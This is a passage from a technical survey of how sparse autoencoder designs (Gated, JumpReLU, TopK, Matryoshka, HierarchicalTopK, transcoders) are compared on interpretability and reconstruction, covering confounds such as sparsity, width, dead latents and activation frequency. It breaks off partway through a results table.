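
Matching on reconstruction does not fully solve this problem. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary reconstructs poorly, so the trained SAE that matches it will be even sparser and will probably have more mixed latents. The correct dictionary then ranks higher only if the interpretability score detects the mixing. Detection and fuzzing test when a latent is active but do not examine its decoder direction, so they could miss a latent that is active in the right places but adds the wrong vector.

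Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should be higher when latents share components of the same features. In the artificial tests, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also performed best on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify labeled concepts.

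This suggests that many published SAEs are too sparse, since L0 values under 100 are common even for large models. But the optimum of 200 is approximate, because some of the similarity curves have wide, shallow minima. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. The best L0 may also differ between latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in one Gemma SAE seemed to represent single features more cleanly than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

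The SAEBench results favor a lower L0 because they measure different things. Explanation scores often improve as L0 falls, while probing performance gets worse once L0 falls too far. A matched comparison limited to very sparse dictionaries could therefore choose a design whose latents are easy to describe but correspond poorly to the model's features. It is especially important to include the upper part of the L0 range from 20 to 200, and values above 200 may be worth testing on some models.

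### One SAE for several sparsities

Training a separate dictionary for every L0 is expensive. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, propose HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at every L0 up to a maximum K. On each token, it ranks the latents by activation and reconstructs the vector from the top one, then the top two, and so on. The training loss is the average error:

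$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here **x̂**ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j largest latents. An ordinary TopK SAE minimizes only the last of these errors, so training doesn't ensure that its few largest latents reconstruct the vector well by themselves.

Balagansky and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents and K = 128 on Gemma-2-2B. At L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, it explained at least as much variance as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each value. Its score on SAEBench's interpretability test was "almost identical" at L0 values of 32 and 128, while the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 tended to score lower than those trained at 32.

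If this result holds more generally, the tradeoff between interpretability and reconstruction is partly due to how people train SAEs. The result also shows why a comparison needs more than one L0. At an L0 of 32, HierarchicalTopK and an ordinary SAE might have similar scores, and HierarchicalTopK's advantage would appear only among dictionaries that reconstruct more accurately.

However, SAEBench's emphasis on strong activations may partly explain the similar scores. HierarchicalTopK uses the same latents at L0 values of 32 and 128, but at 128 it also keeps weaker activations, which the test may largely miss. This does not explain why HierarchicalTopK avoids the drop seen between separately trained SAEs. A test covering the whole range of activations would be more informative.

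The argument about low L0 also raises a concern about the HierarchicalTopK loss, which includes reconstructions from very few latents and so could reward mixing correlated features. Balagansky and colleagues did not compare their latents with known features, so their scores do not rule this out.

Reducing the L0 of an ordinary SAE after training is not a good substitute. When Balagansky and colleagues lowered the L0 of SAEs trained at 128, many latents fell to firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. This happened less with HierarchicalTopK. Raising L0 beyond the training range is also unreliable. BatchTopK reconstructions kept improving up to an L0 of 512, but HierarchicalTopK's advantage held only up to 128, the largest L0 used in its training.

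### How width affects the scores

Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In every design, wider SAEs generally had better interpretability scores and loss recovered. The same trends appeared in SAEs with up to a million latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. But absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

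A trained linear classifier gives the direction in activation space that represents each first letter. The absorption score is the share of the dictionary's contribution in that direction that comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. If the main latents contribute 3 units on a token and other latents contribute 1, the absorption score for that token is 25%.

An interpretability score can easily miss absorption. Suppose a latent is active on 95% of words that start with S but not on "short", because another latent covers that word. The explanation "words that start with S" would still score well, because it describes almost every activation and a random test passage will seldom contain "short" without another word that starts with S.

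Wider SAEs also tend to split latents, replacing a general latent with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Splitting can reveal distinctions that the model makes, but it can also divide one concept into pieces that are each easier to describe, even though they explain nothing new.

Ayonrinde and colleagues offer a test for when a split is worthwhile, which we can apply to the earlier example of red triangles. An SAE can use its "red" and "triangle" latents together, or it can learn three latents that are never active together, for red things that are not triangles, triangles that are not red, and red triangles. Splitting reconstructs equally well and lowers L0. Sending a yes-or-no value that is "yes" with probability p takes an average of

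$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. If each concept is present on 10% of tokens, the results are:

| Red triangles | L0 without splitting | L0 with splitting | Bits without splitting | Bits with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the concepts are independent, so that red triangles make up 1% of tokens, splitting improves sparsity but lengthens the description. When the concepts usually occur together, splitting improves sparsity and shortens the description. Matching on L0 would favor the split in both cases.

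L0 can also penalize a hierarchy of latents. If "animal" is present on 10% of tokens and "bird" on 3%, an SAE that activates both latents on birds has an L0 of 0.13, while an SAE with separate latents for birds and other animals has an L0 of 0.10. But if "bird" is encoded only when "animal" is active, the hierarchical version needs slightly fewer bits per token, 0.557 instead of 0.560. Matryoshka SAEs encourage general and specific latents to coexist, and *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses hierarchical SAEs to organize features into trees. Matching only on L0 could put such designs at a disadvantage.

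Researchers can keep width from distorting a comparison by plotting a separate frontier for each width. They can then compare the gap between designs with the effect of width on either one. If quadrupling the width raises scores by 3 points and the designs differ by 1 point, a modest mismatch in width could reverse the ranking. Averaging over several sparsities can also distort a comparison. Karvonen and colleagues averaged results for L0 values from 40 to 200 to show the effects of width, but they warn against using those averages to compare designs, because each design's L0 values are distributed differently within that range.

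As with sparsity, some of the improvement with width may come from SAEBench's scoring, because at a fixed L0 the average latent in a wider SAE is active less often. By the same rough estimate, a judge that always answered "None" at an L0 of 80 would score about 47% with 4,096 latents and 70% with 65,536. The effect is probably much smaller for informative explanations, but it still raises scores as width increases, which is the trend that Karvonen and colleagues report. A balanced test would help show how much of that trend comes from the scoring.

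### Equal data or equal compute

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens. Compute per token grows in proportion to width, so the widest SAEs (65,536 latents) used about 16 times as much compute as the narrowest (4,096 latents). Their results therefore show what a wider SAE can do with the same data, rather than with the same compute. To match compute, either the narrowest SAEs would have to train on 8 billion tokens or the widest would have to stop after about 31 million.

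Equal compute might not change the width results much. When Karvonen and colleagues tested 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs during training, most of the improvement in many scores came within the first 50 million tokens, so the narrowest SAEs would probably gain little from 16 times as much data. But stopping early might hurt the widest SAEs more, and they caution that longer training may be especially worthwhile for wide dictionaries.

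Training length can also affect comparisons between designs. In the first release of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores rose through training on average, and that TopK SAEs needed fewer tokens than ReLU SAEs to improve. A short training run would therefore favor TopK even if the two designs eventually reached the same score. Researchers can check for this by scoring checkpoints from several stages of training and seeing whether the gap between designs is still changing.

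### Dead and dense latents

An interpretability score usually weights every sampled latent equally, but some latents are active far more often than others. SAEBench excludes dead latents, which rarely or never activate, from the average, though their number can still affect it.

For example, suppose two dictionaries each have 65,536 latents and an L0 of 64, but half the latents in one are dead. Its working latents are active on an average of one token in 512, compared with one in 1,024 for the other dictionary, so they may score lower on interpretability. A researcher could conclude that the design directly makes latents less interpretable, when it actually reduced the number that survived training. Reporting the number of working latents would make the cause easier to find.

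Dead latents can also make a design look better. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training of ReLU SAEs, those SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the original result came from a high proportion of dead latents. This fits the finding that absorption gets worse as width increases, since an SAE with many dead latents behaves like a narrower one.

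Dense latents, at the other extreme, are active on a large share of tokens. They tend to be harder to interpret, as Karvonen and colleagues note, but there may be too few to affect an average noticeably. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents and an L0 of 50. Twenty latents are active on every token and score 55%, while the rest score 85%. The average score is 84.9%. But the dense latents make up 20 of the 50 active latents on a typical token, so if we weight each latent by how often it is active, the average falls to 73%.

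A sample of latents may also miss the dense ones. In this example, about 36% of random samples of 500 latents would include none of them. If the dense latents also have large activations, they could supply much of the reconstruction while contributing almost nothing to the interpretability score. The dictionary would then appear faithful and easy to understand, even though it relied heavily on latents that few people could explain.

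Researchers could address this by reporting a weighted average as well:

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here sᵢ is a latent's score and wᵢ is its weight. Weighting by activation frequency shows how understandable the latents active on a typical token are. Weighting by average squared activation gives more weight to latents that add long vectors to the reconstruction. If two designs rank in the same order with equal and unequal weights, the ranking does not depend on a few dense latents. In a small sample, though, a weighted average may depend heavily on whether the sample includes those latents, so it is better to score all the dense latents separately.

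### Activation frequency as a confound

Activation frequency can also explain why one design scores higher than another at equal reconstruction. In the invented comparison of A and B, B needs 64 active latents to reach a loss increase of 0.08, and A needs about 115. If the dictionaries have the same width, B's latents are active 56% as often on average. B's 3-point lead may come entirely from having rarer latents, which are generally easier to describe.

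B's lead would still be useful, because B reconstructs equally well with latents that activate less often. But A might match B if it were wider. To test this, researchers could widen A and adjust its L0 until it matched B in both loss increase and average activation frequency. If the gap disappeared, B's lead came from its latents activating less often, which A can also achieve by using more latents. If the gap remained, B's latents would be easier to describe for some other reason.

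Two dictionaries whose latents fire equally often on average can still have different mixtures of rare and dense latents. Comparing latents in the same frequency range removes this difference, but the choice of range can determine the result. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, encountered this problem with a model that predicts protein structures. They asked whether stable latents, which reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, are easier to interpret than unstable ones.

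They first compared the most and least stable latents at matched activation frequencies and found no difference. But the matching had selected latents so frequently active that almost none in either group were clearly interpretable. They then sampled less frequent latents, from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency, and tested 141 of them with intruder detection. Nine of the 17 stable latents passed (53%), compared with eight of the 124 others (6.5%).

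The new sample does not give an unbiased estimate of the effect, because Jedryszek and Crook chose the frequency range after seeing where stability seemed to matter. But the effect also depended on frequency in a separate test that did not use a language model as judge. Across 21 layers, they scored latents by how well they matched known protein annotations. Selecting the stable latents raised the share that passed by a factor of 1.72 among those from the 20th to the 60th percentile of frequency in their layer, but made almost no difference among the most frequent fifth.

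A comparison between two dictionary designs could go wrong in the same way. If researchers match latents only at frequencies where nearly all are hard to interpret, or only where nearly all are easy, the designs will look equal. They should compare scores in several frequency ranges, chosen before they see the results, and report how many latents of each design fall into each range.

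## Comparisons among sparse autoencoder designs

The SAE designs introduced in 2024 as successors to the original ReLU version mostly aimed to reconstruct activations better with the same number of active latents. Their developers then checked whether the latents had become harder to understand, and usually found no clear difference. Later benchmarks added tests on which the designs differ more.

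### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE calculates which latents are active separately from how strong their activations are:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 for latents that may be active and 0 for the rest. The second factor estimates the size of each activation. ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Both factors use the same encoder directions but can scale and shift them differently.

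Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and ReLU SAEs at several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, using the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. A training step for a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. Even so, Gated SAEs at many sites needed only half as many active latents for the same reconstruction quality. Their results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B include pairs of dictionaries with nearly equal loss increases:

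| Site | Design | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Average working latent is active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 0.487 | 1 token in 10,400 |
| Residual stream | ReLU | 27.8 | 0.486 | 1 token in 6,300 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 0.018 | 1 token in 5,400 |
| MLP output | ReLU | 56.8 | 0.019 | 1 token in 3,400 |
| Attention output | Gated | 14.8 | 0.004 | 1 token in 8,200 |
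| Attention output | ReLU | 32.6 | 0.004 | 1 token in 5,700 |

The last column is calculated from L0, width and the share of latents in use. At matched reconstruction, Gated latents are active 60 to 70% as often as ReLU latents, although the Gated dictionaries are smaller. Latents that are active less often tend to be easier to describe, so we expect the Gated SAEs to be somewhat more interpretable in a matched comparison.

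To test interpretability, five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The latents appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which design each one came from. They looked for an explanation of the latent's behavior, especially on its strongest activations, and judged whether it was interpretable: "yes" (2 points), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0). The analysis paired ratings of Gated and ReLU latents from the same model, layer, site and rater:

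| Latents | Gated minus ReLU, in points | 90% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents, but that the study can't show they are better. The difference for MLP outputs is a fifth of the scale, and its p-value stays below 0.01 even when tripled to account for testing three sites. But this was a supplementary analysis with only 57 pairs per site, and the raters seem to have differed in how they judged latents.

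The ratings do not give a matched comparison because the pairs differed in L0 and reconstruction quality. The number of working latents could also differ greatly. On the residual stream at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, the ReLU SAEs had about 2,000 to 6,000 working latents, while the Gated SAEs had 37,000 to 44,000.

The Gated SAE reconstructs better than a ReLU SAE partly because it corrects shrinkage and partly because it learns better encoder and decoder directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model by keeping a ReLU SAE's directions and learning new scales and shifts for its activations. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the Gated SAE's advantage in L0 may be less meaningful, because ReLU SAEs have many weak activations that raise L0 while contributing little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that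 pruning these activations after training might narrow the gap.

### JumpReLU SAEs

A JumpReLU SAE computes the same kind of function as a Gated SAE with shared encoder directions, so the designs differ mainly in how they learn it. JumpReLU's L0 penalty gives no gradient for the threshold on any single input, so training estimates how moving the threshold would change the average loss, using inputs whose encoder outputs are close to the threshold.

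Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers. At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs degraded the model's predictions less than the Gated SAEs did, and about as much as the TopK SAEs or slightly less.

The human ratings covered 81 SAEs, chosen by taking the SAEs of each design with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150 at every location. Each of five raters judged one latent from every SAE, for 405 ratings in total. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activations. The three designs had similar distributions of "yes", "maybe" and "no" ratings.

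With only 135 ratings per design, the study could have missed a meaningful difference. If half of each design's latents were interpretable, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two designs would be about 12 percentage points.

The automated test was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash explained the latents and then simulated their activations. The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but the spread within each design was much larger than the difference. The test also has two weaknesses:

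- The simulator predicted activations on the same passages that the explainer had used. It did not see the true activations, but the test shows less about how well an explanation applies to new text.
- The averages combine SAEs with very different L0 values. A small difference between designs could therefore come from the mixture of sparsities.

The human study matched designs on L0, but its results can also inform a comparison at equal reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct better than Gated SAEs at the same L0, so a Gated SAE would need more active latents to match them, which usually lowers its interpretability score. If the two designs are equally interpretable at the same L0, JumpReLU should therefore score slightly higher at equal reconstruction, but the difference is probably too small to detect with 135 ratings per design.

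Part of JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage may come from dense latents. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary (fewer than 80 latents), so a random sample of 135 would probably include none. But 80 such latents would contribute at least eight active latents on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that changing the training loss to remove them might lower JumpReLU's reconstruction quality towards that of Gated SAEs. If so, some of JumpReLU's reconstruction quality comes from latents that the interpretability tests rarely sample.

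### SAEBench's ranking

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared more designs, training every SAE on the same data in the same order. They used the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The seven designs were ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka (with BatchTopK) and p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it behaves more like a count of active latents.

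For the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with L0 below 100, the ranking on loss recovered was:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. P-annealing
7. ReLU

P-annealing and ReLU SAEs still did worse at L0 values from 100 to 500, where the other designs were about equal.

TopK ranks above JumpReLU here, whereas the JumpReLU paper found JumpReLU at least as good. The studies used different models and widths, and the SAEs in the JumpReLU paper were trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million here. Any of these differences might explain the change in order, so the ranking of two designs with similar reconstruction may not hold for another model or amount of training data.

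The interpretability scores distinguish the designs less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues say that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of SAEBench's eight tests and that ReLU SAEs trail the other designs on five, but automated interpretability is not among the tests in either set. They note that it has been hard to find statistically significant differences between designs with such scores. They cite a 2024 comparison by Anthropic's interpretability team in which most newer designs performed about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU SAE.

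The test can distinguish SAEs from much simpler alternatives. Latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs scored substantially higher than MLP neurons, individual coordinates of the residual stream, or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two versions of Pythia-1B, the trained model and one with random weights. Interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, although its SAEs did much better on several other tests. An SAE can therefore get a high interpretability score even when the activations contain little that the model has learned.

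If two designs have almost equal interpretability scores, they differ on the plot mainly in reconstruction. BatchTopK would then look best at low L0 and Matryoshka slightly worse, but the ranking is different on SAEBench's other tests.

### How Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption

The loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of its nested groups. If 𝓜 is the set of group sizes, this part of the loss is

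$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Bussmann and colleagues tried fixed group sizes and sizes drawn at random for each batch. A latent's group depends on its position in the dictionary, so the same latents come first on every token. In HierarchicalTopK the order changes from token to token, so no latent has a permanently general role.

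The nested loss discourages the absorption of general latents by specific ones. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length one, both present on the word "short". An SAE could learn a separate latent for each direction. Or it could learn a latent for words that start with S except "short", and another for "short" that adds both directions at once. The results on the word "short" are:

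| | Active latents | Squared error, whole dictionary | Squared error, first group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorption | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Training an ordinary SAE favors absorption, which gives a perfect reconstruction with fewer active latents. But suppose the first group of a Matryoshka SAE contains the general latent and not the specific one. With absorption, the general latent does not activate on "short", so the first group misses both directions and has twice the error it would have without absorption. This extra error can outweigh the gain in sparsity. If both latents are in the same group, the nested loss does not discourage absorption in this way.

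The example also shows why Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well at equal L0. They use two latents for "short" where another SAE uses one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation. The early latents also have to reconstruct the activation both without the later latents and together with them, so their directions may not be the best for the final reconstruction.

### What the two-axis plot misses

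Matryoshka SAEs did best on SAEBench's first-letter test for absorption, and on several others:

- **Sparse probing**, here with a single latent, covers 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, a programming language or the sentiment of a review.
- **Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) tests whether removing a few latents can correct a biased classifier.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** extends this idea to several classes. Removing the latents for one class should make that class harder to detect without affecting the others.
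- **RAVEL** tests whether changing some latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

For SCR, researchers might train a classifier to separate professors from nurses, using examples in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then remove the latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on data with all four combinations. The score is

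$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where the three accuracies are for the classifier after the removal, the original biased classifier, and one trained directly on profession. If these are 81%, 60% and 95%, the score is 21/35, or 60%.

A design does well on SCR if a small group of latents contains most of the information about gender. If a dictionary spreads that information over 60 narrow latents, removing 20 leaves the rest in place. Each of the 60 could still have a clear explanation and a high interpretability score, so a dictionary can do well on both reconstruction and interpretability and still be a poor tool for finding or removing a concept.

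Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40% for hierarchical SAEs on absorption and SCR, which are large for a design that ranks fifth on loss recovered. P-annealing SAEs do better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that most designs get worse at SCR as they become wider because of feature splitting. Removing 20 latents also affects a smaller share of a wide dictionary, which could also explain the decline, so they varied the number removed from 5 to 500. Wider SAEs of most designs still did worse. ReLU SAEs' scores rose with width but remained the lowest of all.

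Matryoshka's advantage is clearest at L0 values from 40 to 200. Above that, the design is often no better than the others. ReLU SAEs with an L0 over 200 had the best results on single-latent probing. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka lost its advantage on SCR, perhaps because such a small model does not represent professions and demographic groups reliably enough for the test.

The concept-based tests also cover only a small part of each dictionary, because they need labels. A good SCR score shows that a dictionary isolates the tested concepts well compared with other dictionaries, but the thousands of latents that the test never uses may not isolate concepts as well. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range and are noisy. Karvonen and colleagues point out that methods other than SAEs do better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

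### Changing the encoder

All the designs discussed so far calculate their latents with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinear rule. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot always recover the correct activations when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This holds even when a better method could recover them exactly.

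For example, take three feature directions in a plane, each 120° from the others, with at most two features active at once. The three directions add up to zero, so **d**₃ = −**d**₁ − **d**₂. To measure feature 1 correctly when feature 2 is also active, the encoder must output 1 for **d**₁ and 0 for **d**₂, so it outputs −1 for **d**₃. If features 1 and 3 are active with strengths 1 and 0.5, the encoder outputs 0.5 for feature 1 instead of 1. A method that tried each pair of directions would find both strengths exactly.

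O'Neill and colleagues compare four ways to find the activations:

| Method | How it finds the activations |
|---|---|
| SAE | One linear step and a nonlinearity |
| MLP encoder | Several such steps, with the same kind of decoder as the SAE |
| Sparse coding | A separate optimization for each input, with a dictionary learned the same way |
| SAE with inference-time optimization | The trained SAE's decoder, with a separate optimization for each input |

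O'Neill and colleagues found that MLP encoders, given enough compute, predicted the true activations better than SAEs on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time. They also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 activations and report that more complex encoders, such as MLPs, can produce more interpretable latents than an SAE.

The GPT-2 result is evidence for MLP encoders in a matched comparison only to the extent that the dictionaries had similar reconstruction quality and L0. A stronger encoder can change both, for instance by using fewer latents to reconstruct the activation more accurately.

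There is also an argument against using a stronger encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, citing Bricken and colleagues, explain that the language model probably cannot use features that only an elaborate search can recover from an activation, so a simple encoder might be more likely to find the features the model uses. They leave this as an open question.

Experiments with trained Gated and ReLU SAEs suggest that both the encoder and the dictionary matter. To compare the dictionaries directly, the experiments kept each SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with a search procedure. The Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsities, but the best ReLU dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20.

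Dictionaries from denser SAEs often did better in this test, even when the search could use only a few latents. With ten active latents, a decoder trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than one trained at about 10. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later argument that very sparse training produces worse latents. Some of the difference between two designs at low L0 may therefore reflect how well each one learns under a tight sparsity limit, which a comparison at higher L0 would not show.

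### Newer designs and repeated runs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes an SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts what each one explains before choosing the next. This lets the choice of a specific latent depend on the general one already chosen. The paper compares this SAE with BatchTopK on artificial data, in experiments adapted from Bussmann and colleagues' work on Matryoshka SAEs.

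HierarchicalTopK, also from 2025, has results for both interpretability and reconstruction quality at more than one sparsity level. These are more useful for a matched comparison than results from a single pair of dictionaries.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another sparsity. A researcher who trains one dictionary of each design could therefore mistake a difference between runs for one between designs.

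Three of the Gated SAEs, all for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, have the same listed settings, so they give some idea of how much reconstruction varies between runs. Their L0 values were 28.0, 28.5 and 29.3, and their loss increases were 0.251, 0.242 and 0.235 nats. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 27.8 had a loss increase of 0.486 nats, so the difference between the designs is much larger than the variation between these runs.

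Interpretability scores also need to be checked across repeated training runs, since they usually differ less between designs. SAEBench does not mention repeating training with different random seeds. The JumpReLU rating study had three dictionaries per design at each location, but each had a different L0, so it could not separate variation between runs from the effect of sparsity. When van der Ben and colleagues scored BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs on two models, the order of the designs changed with the model and the scoring method. Training each design several times at every sparsity would show how much of this change comes from variation between runs.

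## Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Interpretability scores differ little between SAE designs, but they differ more when researchers change what the dictionary has to predict. In 2025, Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than SAEs with the same width and number of active latents, while doing less damage to the model's predictions. Part of that advantage comes from a linear path that the interpretability score does not cover.

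### The 2024 comparison

Dunefsky and colleagues had already compared the two designs, using ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty. To test interpretability, they took 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input. They shuffled the latents and judged each one from the text that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from:

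| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The observed difference in the share of interpretable latents is 6 percentage points, but with samples this small, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points. The study therefore gives no reason to think transcoder latents are harder to understand, but it can't show that they are easier.

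A clearer difference appeared among the interpretable latents. Sixteen of the SAE's 38 seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with six of the transcoder's 41. Such latents are very easy to describe, so having more of them might raise the SAE's automated interpretability score.

To test reconstruction, Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with a different set of SAEs, trained on MLP outputs. They plotted the model's loss against L0 for one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The transcoders matched or outperformed the SAEs on all three, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. But the researchers trained both with a learning rate they had tuned on transcoders, and they acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders with other settings.

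The two tests can't be combined into a comparison at matched reconstruction quality, because the SAE that the researchers rated by hand had a different target from the SAEs in the reconstruction plots, and those plots match dictionaries on L0 rather than reconstruction quality.

Transcoders also have an advantage in circuit tracing that neither axis measures. Suppose that latent i in one layer has activation zᵢ and decoder direction **d**ᵢ, and that latent j in a later layer has encoder direction **e**ⱼ. On the same token, the direct contribution of i to j is

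$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Unlike the activation, the product in brackets depends only on the weights and not on the text, so a researcher can find out what tends to activate a latent without reading any examples. In one case study on GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues followed these connections back from an unknown latent to latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the unknown latent responded to semicolons inside academic citations, and the text that activated it most confirmed the guess.

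### The skip transcoder

Paulo and colleagues add a linear path to a TopK transcoder:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The first term is the sparse part, whose latents people try to interpret. The second multiplies the whole input by a matrix that is the same for every token. Training starts with W₂ and W_skip at zero and **b**₂ at the average MLP output, so the untrained transcoder outputs the same vector for every token.

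The linear path helps because a plain transcoder's output can change in only a few directions in response to small changes in its input. As long as the same k latents stay active, the output is a linear function of the input whose matrix has rank at most k, so a small change in the input can move the output in at most k independent directions. An MLP is also roughly linear for small changes, but its matrix has much higher rank. In Pythia-160M, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, a plain transcoder with k = 32 replaces a map of rank up to 768 with one of rank at most 32.

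For example, suppose an MLP halves every entry of its input and, on text about chess, also adds one vector. A skip transcoder can reproduce the output exactly with a single latent for chess, because W_skip can do the halving. A plain transcoder needs the chess latent plus enough others to approximate the halved input, which points in a different direction on almost every token.

An SAE has the same limit on rank, but adding a linear path isn't a useful remedy because the SAE's input is also its target. The path could copy the input to the output and give a perfect reconstruction with no latents active. In a comparison between skip transcoders and SAEs, only the skip transcoders can use a dense path.

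### What Paulo and colleagues measured

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on MLPs in Pythia-160M. For Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, they trained only SAEs and skip transcoders. All the SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output. They trained each dictionary with TopK on 8 billion tokens, from the Pile for the Pythia models and from RedPajama v2 for the others, using only mean squared error as the loss.

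Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations from examples across the whole range of activations. It also scored them, using 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts per latent for detection and fuzzing. The paper measures the loss increases on 500,000 tokens of web text and gives them as percentages, not in nats. If the percentages are relative to the original loss, a 1% increase on a loss of 3 nats is 0.03 nats.

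| Model | k | Design | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
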